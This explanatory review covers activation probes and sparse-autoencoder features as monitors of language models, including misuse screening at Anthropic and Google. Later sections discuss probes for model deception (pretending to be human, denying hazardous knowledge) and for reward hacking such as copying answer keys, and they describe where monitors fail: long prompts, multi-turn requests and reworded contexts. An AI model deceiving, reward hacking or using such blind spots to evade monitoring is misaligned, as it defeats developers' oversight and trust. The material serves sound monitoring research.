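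GateWatch is most accurate when the answer depends on which topics or tones appear in the text. On 13 tasks of this kind, such as detecting spam or sentiment, it beat the SAE probe by 2.57 points on average. On 11 tasks that depend on relations, such as whether one sentence follows from another, it trailed by 5.58 points.

Short rules also take little memory and compute to run. A GateWatch probe takes 26 KiB of memory, compared with 113 KiB for logistic regression on raw activations. The SAE probe takes 115,261 KiB with the whole SAE encoder loaded, but only about 1.8 MiB with just the parts it uses. With 1,000 GateWatch probes running alongside, the language model kept 97 to 98 per cent of its normal speed. An efficient version of logistic regression on all layers kept 95 to 96 per cent, so speed alone is not a strong reason to choose GateWatch.

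Spanioli and David argue that readable rules expose shortcuts, meaning patterns that predict the labels in one dataset without involving the concept. They don't identify a specific shortcut, though some of their rules look suspicious. One three-feature rule for whether a sentence is grammatical is 80 per cent accurate. One feature's description mentions legal terms, and another's mentions financial performance and scientific findings. The dataset may contain a shortcut involving these subjects, or the descriptions may be wrong, and we can't tell which from the formula.

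For AI-generated text, GateWatch scored 98.84 per cent and the SAE probe 97.81 per cent. But 98.8 per cent of the test texts belong to one class, so a rule that always chose that class would do just as well.

### Where the descriptions come from

GateWatch takes its descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public website where language models have described many SAE features. In the usual procedure, a language model is given passages that strongly activate a feature and writes a phrase that covers them. To test the phrase, a second model is given it with new passages and predicts where the feature will be active. The description's score depends on how closely these predictions match the real activations.

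The choice of passages matters when testing a feature's description, just as the choice of negative examples matters when testing a probe. If a feature is active only on clauses about ending a contract, the description "legal language" will look nearly perfect when tested against random web text. Only other legal passages would show that it is too broad. Descriptions based on the strongest activations can also mislead, as with the neuron that looked German.

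Spanioli and David say that Neuronpedia's descriptions are sometimes vague and occasionally wrong. One feature in their spam rule is described as "punctuation and capitalization cues that indicate the tone and structure of sentences", which could apply to almost any text.

In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) propose a way to check features without descriptions. For each feature, they take pairs of images that activate it and divide the number of features active on both images by the number active on either. If the first image activates features 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the second activates 1, 2, 3 and 5, the overlap is 3/5, or 0.6. A high average across pairs suggests that the images belong together. One feature with an average of 0.12 mixed islands with musical instruments, and another with 0.05 mixed animals, textures,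 boats and food.

The score can flag features that probably have no simple description, but it can't confirm that a particular description is right. It may also wrongly flag features for broad properties. For example, a feature for the colour red could be active on images with little else in common. Filus and Pokuciński tested only image models and models that combine images with text, so it's unclear how well the method would work on language models.

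### Exceptions that a description leaves out

A feature's description can fit every text where the feature is active and still mislead, because the feature may be inactive on other texts that also fit the description. Chanin and colleagues study this problem, called feature absorption, in *A is for Absorption* (2024). It can happen when one concept always implies another, as "golden retriever" implies "dog".

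The sparsity penalty in SAE training can favor combining two concepts into one feature. Suppose a model represents a golden retriever as d + g, where d is the direction for dogs and g is a perpendicular direction for what distinguishes the breed, both of length 1. An SAE could use one feature for each direction, each with an activation of 1, giving an L1 penalty proportional to 2. Or it could use a single feature that points along d + g, with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstruct the model's activation perfectly, but the single feature has a smaller penalty.

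A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can learn a "dog" feature that is active for poodles and terriers but not for golden retrievers, because a separate golden retriever feature activates instead. Everything that activates the dog feature is a dog, so the description "dogs" would pass most tests. But a rule that relied on the feature would miss golden retrievers, and a person reading the rule would have no reason to expect that.

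Chanin and colleagues measured absorption on a simpler concept, the first letter of a word. They trained sparse probes on SAE features and raised k one step at a time. If F1 jumps when a probe gets another feature, the SAE has probably split the concept between features. F1 jumped for the letter L between k = 1 and k = 2 but hardly changed for N. After finding the main features for a letter, they counted how often a different feature took over their role. Absorption was more common in SAEs with more features and in those with fewer active at once. The SAEs they tested came from Gemma Scope, the collection that also supplied the SAEs for GateWatch.

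Nobody has a list of the true features in a real language model, so it is hard to tell how much an SAE has missed. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) avoids this problem by generating artificial activations from 16,384 known directions in 768 dimensions. About two-thirds of the features belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature can be active only if its more general parent is. SAEs should do well on this data because it fits the assumptions behind their design, but none of the designs tested recovered the features perfectly. Real models may be harder still, since their concepts might not all correspond to single directions.

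### Dictionaries from different training runs

Training an SAE starts from random numbers set by a seed, and a different seed can produce a different dictionary. One run might learn a single feature for dogs, while another learns separate features for large and small breeds. Both dictionaries could rebuild the activations about equally well, so the training objective would give little reason to prefer either.

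Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with 4,096 features for their 16,384 known directions, because they expect real models to have more features than any SAE can hold. Such an SAE has to leave out or merge many concepts, and two runs may differ in which ones.

Better training can reduce seed dependence, at least for the most influential features, as Delisle and Tan's repair for massive activations showed.

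A GateWatch rule over feature 15,919 at layer 9 applies only to one particular SAE. If someone retrains the SAE, they have to rebuild the rule, and its inputs may have different meanings. The original rule can still be right, because two SAEs can divide the same activations into different features and both be accurate. But this dependence on the SAE is a reason not to treat one SAE's features as the concepts the model itself uses. A simple check would be to build the same probe on SAEs trained with different random seeds and see whether people draw the same conclusions from each.

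### When the wording around a request changes

Even with a fixed dictionary, the active features can change when the context does. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested this with 1,000 short prompts and 27 SAEs from eight language models. Mei and Ma altered each prompt but left one phrase intact, then compared the features active on the last token of that phrase. The table shows the number of features active both before and after the change, divided by the number active at either time.

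| Change to the prompt | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant sentence in front | 0.38 |
| A competing task in front | 0.36 |
| An instruction about how to respond | 0.39 |
| A format label, such as "Prompt:" | 0.38 |
| Extra punctuation | 0.69 |
| One word replaced by a similar one | 0.78 |

Adding a label such as "Prompt:" changed the active features far more than replacing a word did. Mei and Ma call such shifts redistribution. Some of the change is probably legitimate, because a model should respond to new context. In the smallest Pythia model, blocking attention to the added text removed more than 90 per cent of the typical change in the features that responded most consistently. So the model's activations had changed, not just the SAE's description of them. Mei and Ma don't report how much the raw activations changed, so it's unclear how much the SAE adds to the shift in features.

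To see how these shifts affect a probe, Mei and Ma trained two probes to recognise harmful requests, one on Gemma 3 4B and one on Llama 3.1 8B. The probes' AUC stayed above 0.90 under every kind of change, but between 4.2 and 9.5 per cent of their decisions changed. Because the probes are linear, the change in a probe's score is an exact sum over its features:

change in score = Σⱼ wⱼ × (change in zⱼ)

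A feature's effect on a change in the probe's score depends on both its weight and how much its activation changes. A feature with a weight of 2 that increases by 0.1 adds 0.2 to the score, while one with a weight of 0.5 that increases by 3 adds 1.5. The largest weights alone therefore don't explain why a decision changed. Mei and Ma instead selected features whose activations changed strongly and usually in the same direction across several versions of a prompt. On new versions, these features contributed about twice as much to the change in score as the features with the largest weights.

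The probes used 415 and 862 features, but short lists were still useful. For each prompt and type of change, Mei and Ma selected at most 20 features. Restoring those features' original values in the probe corrected about 72 per cent of the errors on altered prompts. However, a list for one kind of change accounted for fewer errors when they applied it to another, so no single short list explained all of a probe's mistakes.

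A GateWatch rule might be more fragile than these probes. In the rule "(A or B) and not C", switching on C reverses every positive decision, while a decision based on a sum over hundreds of features can often stay the same when one feature changes. Spanioli and David measured accuracy only on fixed benchmark texts, so this is still untested.

### Using the descriptions to repair a classifier

The best evidence that people can understand SAE features well enough to use them comes from Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They trained a linear classifier on activations from a 70-million-parameter Pythia model to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could learn gender instead of profession and still match every label.

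Their method for correcting this, called SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each SAE feature in the model affects the classifier's output, and keep those with large effects.
2. Have a person inspect each of these features and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Ablate the irrelevant ones by setting them to zero.
4. If needed, train the classifier further on the same biased data.

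Testing every feature separately would take too long, so Marks and colleagues first approximated each feature's effect. They measured how steeply the output changes with the feature's activation and multiplied that slope by the activation's distance from zero. Because the slope can vary over that distance, they measured it at ten points.

This left 67 features. To interpret each one, the researchers read the passages that activated it most and looked at which words the model became more or less likely to predict when they ablated it. Ablation is useful because it shows a feature's effects, while most descriptions cover only what activates it. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant, including some that promoted words associated with women.

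They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, "agreement with gender" is how often the classifier's answers match gender, so 50 per cent would mean no relation. The worst group is the one of these four that the classifier labelled least accurately.

| Method | Accuracy on profession | Agreement with gender | Accuracy on worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
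| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen using balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen using balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The full method did almost as well as training on balanced data, which Marks and colleagues hadn't used in the repair. Choosing the features by human judgement also worked at least as well as choosing them with balanced labels. The descriptions must therefore have been accurate enough to predict what removing the features would do. The researchers couldn't do the same with neurons, because they found almost none of them interpretable.

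SHIFT worked much better than the pruning by relevance that Kantamneni and colleagues tried, probably in part because gender was an unusually clear target. It matched the training labels perfectly, and words such as "she" make it easy to recognise in a feature's examples. A subtler shortcut might involve features that look relevant to the task, so people would keep them.

The experiment also covered only one small model and one pair of professions, and the researchers who judged the features already knew what the bias was. The main comparison doesn't test removing a random set of 55 of the 67 features, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement would have come from removing any similarly large set. SHIFT needs SAEs throughout the model, and these left between 1 and 15 per cent of the variance in activations unexplained. A person can't inspect a shortcut in that remainder, because no feature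 represents it.

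## How well do probes monitor models in use?

A company can screen for dangerous requests by having a second language model check every conversation. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, Anthropic, 2025) reports that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen Claude 3.5 Sonnet added about 25 per cent to the cost of running Sonnet. A probe avoids nearly all of this cost because it reuses activations that the main model has already computed.

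### Why a probe costs so little

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) argues that a probe adds effectively no computation, by comparing it with a separate monitoring model. In a model with 46 layers and 4,096 coordinates in each, a linear probe on all the layers multiplies 188,416 numbers by their weights and adds up the results, which takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

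The probes that Anthropic and Google describe using on their products are dense. Anthropic's probe uses every coordinate of every layer, and Google's passes the whole residual stream at one layer through a small neural network.

There is less evidence on sparser monitors, and it gives little reason to expect that they reduce computation. Tillman and Mossing recommend SAE probes over raw-activation probes when no computing power is available for an extra prompt. They set up their SAE so that each feature can be computed separately, so a probe with 1,000 features needs only 1,000 of the SAE's 512,000 directions. But each feature is a weighted sum over the whole activation vector, so the probe does roughly 1,000 times as much arithmetic as a linear probe on the same vector. This is still far less computation than running another model.

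Probes may need only a few features to monitor models well. Tillman and Mossing found that accuracy didn't depend much on the number of features, and that ten were competitive for detecting harassment when training data was plentiful. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) reports that SAE features and dense activations performed about equally well for detecting deception. GateWatch's short formulas save memory, but they slowed the main model almost as much as dense probes did. The case for a sparse monitor therefore depends mainly on whether people can read it.

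### One harmful request in 10,000

Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a probe has a recall of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. Out of a million requests, 100 are harmful and the probe flags 90 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless requests. Only about 1 per cent of the 10,089 flagged requests are therefore harmful. A company that refused every flagged request would refuse about 110 harmless requests for each harmful one.

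A second check that uses more compute can fix this. In the table, where all the figures are invented, the second check has a recall of 95 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. The "looser" probe has a lower threshold, which raises its recall to 98 per cent and its false-positive rate to 5 per cent.

| Monitor | Harmful requests flagged, of 100 | Harmless requests flagged | Flags that are right |
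|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Second check alone, on every request | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Probe, then second check | 86 | 100 | 46% |
| Looser probe, then second check | 93 | 500 | 16% |

The second check is no better than the probe at avoiding false alarms when it runs alone. Together they raise far fewer, because both have to flag a harmless request wrongly to cause one. The pair misses some harmful requests, since the second check runs only on requests that the probe flags. Lowering the probe's threshold catches most of these, but it also causes more false alarms and makes the second check run more often.

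The calculation assumes that the two monitors make independent mistakes. In practice, if the probe wrongly flags a harmless question about pathogens, another classifier is more likely to wrongly flag that question than an ordinary one. If the second check wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the harmless requests that reached it, instead of 1 per cent, only 4 per cent of the final flags would be right.

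The cost of such a system is

total cost = cost of probe + f × cost of second check

where f is the fraction of harmless requests that the probe passes on. Harmful requests are too rare to affect the bill. If the probe costs 0.1 per cent as much as the main model, and the second check costs as much as the main model itself, then passing on 1 per cent of requests gives a total of 1.1 per cent. Passing on 5 per cent gives 5.1 per cent.

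### Screening requests at Anthropic

In 2025, Cunningham and colleagues trained probes to detect prompts seeking information about biological weapons. They used about 70,000 artificial prompts, half of them harmful, and compared the probes with classifiers fine-tuned from smaller models in the same family. They scored detection by averaging recall over false-positive rates from 0.1 to 10 per cent, because an ordinary AUC depends too much on thresholds that no company would use.

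A probe on the average activation did worse than the smallest classifier, whose running cost was 0.6 per cent of the main model's. In a long prompt, the dangerous part may be too short to move the average. The researchers kept the probe's weights but changed how they combined its scores. They scored each token separately and computed a moving average that favours recent tokens:

mₜ = 0.5 sₜ + 0.5 mₜ₋₁

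The prompt's score is the highest value of the moving average m. Suppose that ordinary tokens score 0.1 and four tokens in a row score 0.9. Over those four tokens, m rises to 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.85, so the prompt scores 0.85. The plain mean of a 1,000-token prompt would be only 0.103.

With this change, the probe performed somewhere between classifiers that use 2 and 9 per cent as much compute as the main model. A probe that read the activations after an added question performed in the same range but used more compute. Retraining only the main model's last layer as a classifier worked better still, about as well as a separate model using 25 per cent as much compute as the main model. Anthropic kept the methods' true compute requirements confidential and published illustrative figures, such as 0.1 per cent for a probe and 4.25 per cent for the retrained layer. The ranking of the methods by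 compute is believable, but the exact savings are uncertain.

The researchers then used each low-compute method to screen prompts for the largest classifier. Screening with the moving-average probe or the retrained layer cut compute more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance. Some combinations performed slightly better than the largest classifier alone, probably because the screen removed some harmless prompts that the classifier would have flagged.

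The 2026 system monitors the answer as well as the request, and it updates its score while the model is writing. This makes training harder, because each label covers a whole exchange but the probe has to produce a score at every token. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe's score for that paragraph towards 1 in the harmful exchange and towards 0 in the other, so it would settle at 0.5.

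To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's raw score over the last 16 tokens and weight the training loss at each token by

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σᵤ exp(z̄ᵤ)

where z̄ₜ is the averaged score. A token with an averaged score of 3 gets about 400 times the weight of one with a score of −3. The probe can therefore treat the opening paragraph as harmless at almost no penalty, even if the exchange turns harmful later. A confident false alarm on a harmless exchange is heavily penalised, which makes sense because a single flag stops the answer.

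The researchers set each classifier to flag 0.1 per cent of a public collection of ordinary conversations. At that setting, the probe detected harmful exchanges almost as well as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and better than a classifier about a third of that size. It was trained on activations from every layer, and versions that used fewer layers did worse. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did.

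Averaging the probe's and the Haiku classifier's scores worked much better than using either alone. Their rankings of exchanges were less similar than those of the two external classifiers, which fits the idea that the probe and the Haiku classifier make different mistakes. The researchers chose the weights for the average on the test data, which inflates the result, but equal weights did nearly as well.

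In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the Haiku classifier. The verdict on those combines both scores, with 55 per cent of the weight on the probe's. Anthropic tested this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, in a "shadow" deployment, meaning that it scored the traffic without acting on it. The table gives costs relative to the previous generation of classifiers.

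| System | Relative computing cost | Share of traffic it would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for request and answer | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The paper's headline result is a 40-fold saving over the single classifier. Part of that comes from newer models and more efficient software, so the eightfold saving over the two-classifier system is a better measure of the probe's contribution. The paper also compares its system's refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent Anthropic reported for an earlier system, but two other systems in the table have lower refusal rates.

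Nobody had labelled the traffic, so the low refusal rate doesn't show what share of refusals were correct. Out of a million exchanges, the probe would forward about 55,000 and the system would refuse 500. If 100 exchanges were harmful and the system caught 90, then 90 of the 500 refusals, or 18 per cent, would be correct. That would be much better than one in a hundred, but most of the refused users would still have done nothing wrong.

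### When the prompt is very long

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes probes that Google's researchers trained on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They used middle-layer activations from 3,175 training prompts, none of them long. They trained each probe design from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest error on validation data. Some of the test prompts contained a harmful request hidden among whole code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

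The last column of the table shows the average error over all the test sets, short and long. In this average, a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed harmful request.

| Detector | Long harmful prompts missed | Long ordinary prompts flagged | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.63% |
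| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, highest token scores | 0.0% | 44.0% | 21.93% |
| Attention probe, best short window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The mean fails for the same reason as at Anthropic. An attention probe should do better because it learns which tokens to weight most, but the weights have to add up to 1. Suppose a request contains 50 harmful tokens and the probe gives each of them 100 times the weight of an ordinary token. The harmful tokens have 84 per cent of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but only 0.6 per cent in a prompt of 900,000. In the paper's results, the attention probe raised no false alarms and missed 88 per cent of harmful prompts, which contradicts the paper's explanation at one point that the probe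 raised too many flags in long prompts.

Max pooling, which takes the highest token score, avoids the dilution but is prone to false alarms in long texts. The max-pooled probe flagged 44 per cent of ordinary long prompts. The moving average is also prone to false alarms, but less so.

The researchers' preferred design calculates an attention-weighted average over each sliding window of ten tokens and takes the highest, so a harmful passage shares the weight with only a few neighbouring tokens. They also had an automated system propose and test about 2,500 designs, the best of which performed about as well as theirs.

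Training on long prompts worked slightly better, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations didn't fit in the processors' memory. A better way of combining scores gave most of the benefit without that expense. But the preferred probe still missed 26 per cent of conversations that became harmful over several turns, and the training data had only 41 examples of that kind.

In the paper's results, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro both had lower weighted errors than any probe, although several probes beat the smaller Flash-Lite. This conflicts with the paper's text, which says one probe outperforms all the language models tested. The probes came close to the larger models' performance at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google says this work informed the misuse probes it now runs in Gemini products.

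### Which requests to pass on

Anthropic's system passes on the requests with the highest scores. Google's researchers used two thresholds instead:

- below the lower threshold, accept the request
- above the upper threshold, flag it
- in between, ask a language model

A probe can screen requests and pass only those it is unsure about to a language model. With about 8 per cent of requests going to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the pair had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. Another setting beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of its cost. The error bars are wide, however, and most of the settings overlap. Flagging requests with high probe scores without a second check is also risky when harmful requests are rare, because false alarms can outnumber correct flags even with a strict upper threshold.

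*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* chooses which conversations get a second check with a rule that would be hard to apply to live traffic. The researchers trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, such as those about medical or financial decisions. To combine a probe with a language model, they ranked all the conversations by probe score, sent those nearest the middle to the language model, and averaged the two scores for each. Half of their test conversations were high-stakes, so the two classes met near the middle of the ranking. If only one conversation in 10,000 were high-stakes, the middle would consist almost entirely of low-stakes ones that the probe had already judged correctly.

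The study's probes were trained on conversations written by GPT-4o and tested on six other datasets, including medical notes and requests to AI assistants. Their mean AUC was above 0.91, similar to that of language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. But at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the best probe caught only 43 per cent of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55 per cent for the best language model. If one conversation in 10,000 were high-stakes, about one in 230 of the probe's flags would be correct.

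The researchers suggest running the probe at a false-positive rate of 20 to 40 per cent and passing everything it flags to a second check. Recall is much higher at those rates, but the second check would have to process at least a fifth of all traffic. In their experiments, screening with the probe typically cut the cost of a language-model monitor by a factor of two or three, a far smaller reduction than at Anthropic.

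Single words caused some mistakes. The probe gave a high score to a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", and a low score when the researchers removed "emergency". Adding 32 labelled examples from the kind of conversation being monitored improved the probes noticeably, and with more examples they outperformed even the prompted 70-billion-parameter model.

All these scores may be somewhat too high. GPT-4o labelled the test data too, and the researchers discarded conversations where it was unsure or gave a middling rating. A real monitor would have to handle those conversations.

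### Lies and cheating

When a probe monitors for dangerous requests, a second reader can usually check its classifications by reading the text. Deception is harder to check because a lie and an honest mistake can look the same. A monitor that used the model's activations to tell them apart would provide information that a reader can't get from the output.

Early results were promising. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tested several probes on deceptive answers. For one probe, they added the question "Was your last response deceptive?", filled in "No" as the model's answer, and trained on the activations that followed. According to Moustafa and colleagues, this probe separated deceptive answers from honest ones almost perfectly.

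Moustafa and colleagues then tried this method and others on four kinds of lie that differed from the training examples. The table shows AUC for probes about two-thirds of the way through Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. For the last column, the researchers trained the follow-up probe on half of each test set and tested it on the other half.

| The lie | Linear probe | Follow-up question | Follow-up question, trained on the same kind of lie |
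|---|---|---|---|
| Pretending to be something else, such as a human | 0.84 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.56 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Denying knowledge of how to do something hazardous | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

With an AUC of 0.13, the linear probe scored an honest answer above a lie 87 per cent of the time. Perhaps a denial of dangerous knowledge resembles the cautious, honest answers in the training data. The high figures in the last column show that something in the activations separates lies from honest answers within each test set, but a probe trained on other lies didn't detect it. It could be deception or some other difference between the two groups of answers.

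Training probes on more varied data can help. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested deception probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. With standard training, probes did worse on larger models. When Kumar trained the probes on text in several styles, mean AUC on unseen styles rose to about 0.98 for both the 4-billion and the 27-billion-parameter model. Narrow training data therefore caused the failures, at least where only the style changed. A new kind of lie is a bigger change than a new style, so we can't tell from this result whether varied data would fix the failures in the table.

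A related problem is reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well on a task without doing what its developers wanted, for instance by copying an answer key. In September 2026 Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, published probes for this behaviour. Its own account, *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), covers three open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three sets of tasks that require a model to act over many steps. It reports reward hacking in 50 to 96 per cent of attempts.

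That range depends on a broad definition. Goodfire's examples include reasoning about hidden tests and reciting a solution from memory, as well as more obvious cheating.

The researchers looked for a signal by subtracting the mean activation on one group of simple, artificial code examples from the mean on another. They searched for internet text that strongly activated the resulting direction. One passage described manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests, and another described an AI system that hid information it would need later. These examples fit the idea of gaming a measure, though the strongest activations can be misleading. Goodfire says its probes work well outside their training data and catch cases that language models miss when reading the monitored model's written reasoning.

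Such a probe benefits from a high base rate. If half of all attempts involved reward hacking, a probe with a recall of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent would be right in 99 per cent of its flags. If only one attempt in 10,000 did, it would be right in about 1 per cent. A developer might therefore act directly on the probe's flags during training but need a second check for a model in use, whether or not the model itself relies on the signal the probe detects.

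### Training on one to ten examples

A developer may have millions of records of a model behaving well and only three of it deceiving someone. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, first presented at a 2025 workshop, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether plentiful negative examples can make up for a shortage of positive ones.

They trained probes to detect spam emails from activations in Gemma-2-9B, and dishonest answers from activations in Llama-3.3-70B. They trained some probes on equal numbers of positive and negative examples, and others on the same few positives but 1,750 negatives for spam or 340 for dishonesty. The linear and SAE probes gave the rare class more weight in training, since otherwise a probe could do well by always predicting "no". The table shows the average gain from using many negatives, for the five probes with the highest AUC.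 Recall is measured at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent.

| Test | AUC, 1–10 positives | Recall, 1–10 positives | AUC, 50–150 positives | Recall, 50–150 positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | +0.045 | +0.093 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| Dishonest answers | +0.055 | +0.034 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Spam text messages (probe trained on emails) | +0.012 | −0.031 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

A simple calculation suggests why extra negatives help most when positives are scarce. Suppose a probe's direction is the difference between two class means, and each coordinate has a variance of 1 within each class. With five examples of each class, the error in each coordinate of the difference has a variance of 1/5 + 1/5, or 0.40. Keeping the five positives but using 1,750 negatives lowers the variance to about 0.20, and adding more negatives cannot bring it below that. With 100 examples of each class, the variance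 is only 0.02, and extra negatives can reduce it by at most 0.01.

The gain didn't carry over well to text messages. With 1 to 10 positives, AUC rose slightly but recall fell, and with 50 to 150 positives both fell. This may be because a probe trained on hundreds of ordinary office emails learns in detail what those emails look like, which is of little use for text messages. A company that trains a monitor on one product and runs it on another could have the same problem.

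Tyagi and Heimersheim also asked GPT-4o-mini to write more spam, based on between one and ten real examples. For the five best probes, doubling the number of positives this way worked best, raising AUC by 0.026 and recall by about ten percentage points, roughly as much as doubling the number of real examples. Averaged over all 13 types of probe, tripling worked best. At 10 or 20 times the original number, performance generally fell, probably because the probes began to detect GPT-4o-mini's style. But SAE probes with 1,024 features kept improving on emails, which slightly favours sparser probes when data is scarce.

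Among Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, larger ones also tended to need fewer positive examples, though the trend wasn't perfectly steady.

These tests do not fully support the title's claim that such probes are reliable. Spam is an easy concept for a language model, and the researchers kept only the examples where the model already gave the right answer. They also note that some of the artificial spam messages were very similar to one another. For a new kind of misbehaviour, the misbehaving model itself might be the only system able to write realistic examples, and its developers could not easily check whether those examples were accurate or varied enough.

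## Does an accurate probe show that the model represents the concept?

A probe's accuracy alone does not show that the model represents the concept, let alone that the model uses it, although the probe can still serve as a monitor if no one knows why it works. The probe may have learned the task from its training labels, using the activations for little more than the identity of each word. Or it may detect something that merely correlates with the concept in the data, such as the format of a question.

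### Random labels for each word

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for the first error. They probed ELMo, an older language model, for parts of speech, using 45 tags such as noun and verb. They then created a control task by giving each distinct word a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word appears. The tags in this example are invented:

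| Word in context | Real tag | Control tag |
|---|---|---|
| the **dog** barked | noun | adverb |
| the **cat** slept | noun | verb |
| they **run** home | verb | adjective |
| a long **run** | noun | adjective |

A probe can learn that "dog" and "cat" are nouns from whatever their activations share with those of other nouns. The control tags follow no such pattern. To predict them, the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag, and it can only guess at words that were missing from its training data. Hewitt and Liang define

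selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They compared linear probes with small neural networks that have one hidden layer. They also tested versions of both that had to compress the activation vector into ten numbers before predicting a tag.

| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
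| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger network scores only 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real tags, but it can memorise nearly all the random ones, so its accuracy on the real task is weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's. Dropout, then the most popular way to limit a probe's complexity, did not reliably raise selectivity.

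Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which is closer to the input, and that the probe uses it as a shortcut.

A high control score shows only that a probe could have memorised the real tags. The score also depends on the activations, since a probe can't memorise a word's tag unless the activations identify the word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the method on these grounds. Its probe, which gives the language model the task through a prompt, reached 74 per cent accuracy on random tags, only about 20 points below its accuracy on real ones. By the usual reasoning, it was the least selective probe in the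 comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

### Is there anything to find that the sentence lacks?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) raised a more basic objection in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They treat probing as estimating the mutual information between a label, such as part of speech, and the model's activations. A language model's layers can't add information that the sentence lacked. If every sentence also gets different activations, which is a mild assumption, one could in principle recover the sentence from its activations. The activations then contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the sentence does. This is true of good and bad models alike, so on this definition a probe can't reveal anything about the model.

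The argument also contradicts the usual advice to keep probes simple. A probe's errors can only make the estimate of I(T; R) too low, so the most accurate probe gives the best estimate, however complex it is. Pimentel and colleagues call the choice between "the representation encodes it" and "the probe learned it" a false dichotomy. They also question why a good probe should be bad at memorising, since people learn much of their language by memorising words.

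They propose a different baseline, a vector that ignores context, and measure how much the activations add to it. For English, uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits with no vector, 0.39 bits given a fastText vector and 0.23 bits given BERT's activation. BERT's advantage over fastText was therefore 0.16 bits, or 4.4 per cent of the initial uncertainty. BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages tested, which suggests that parts of speech depend too little on context to be a good test of a model that uses it.

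In Turkish, the measured uncertainty was higher with BERT (0.36 bits) than with fastText (0.23). In theory this can't happen, because BERT's activation determines the word and the word determines the fastText vector, but a probe with limited training data can't extract all the information in an activation. An encrypted letter likewise contains the same information as the original, but a reader without the key can't use it. Pimentel and colleagues accept that a model may make information easier to extract, and they recommend that researchers define and measure this ease of extraction.

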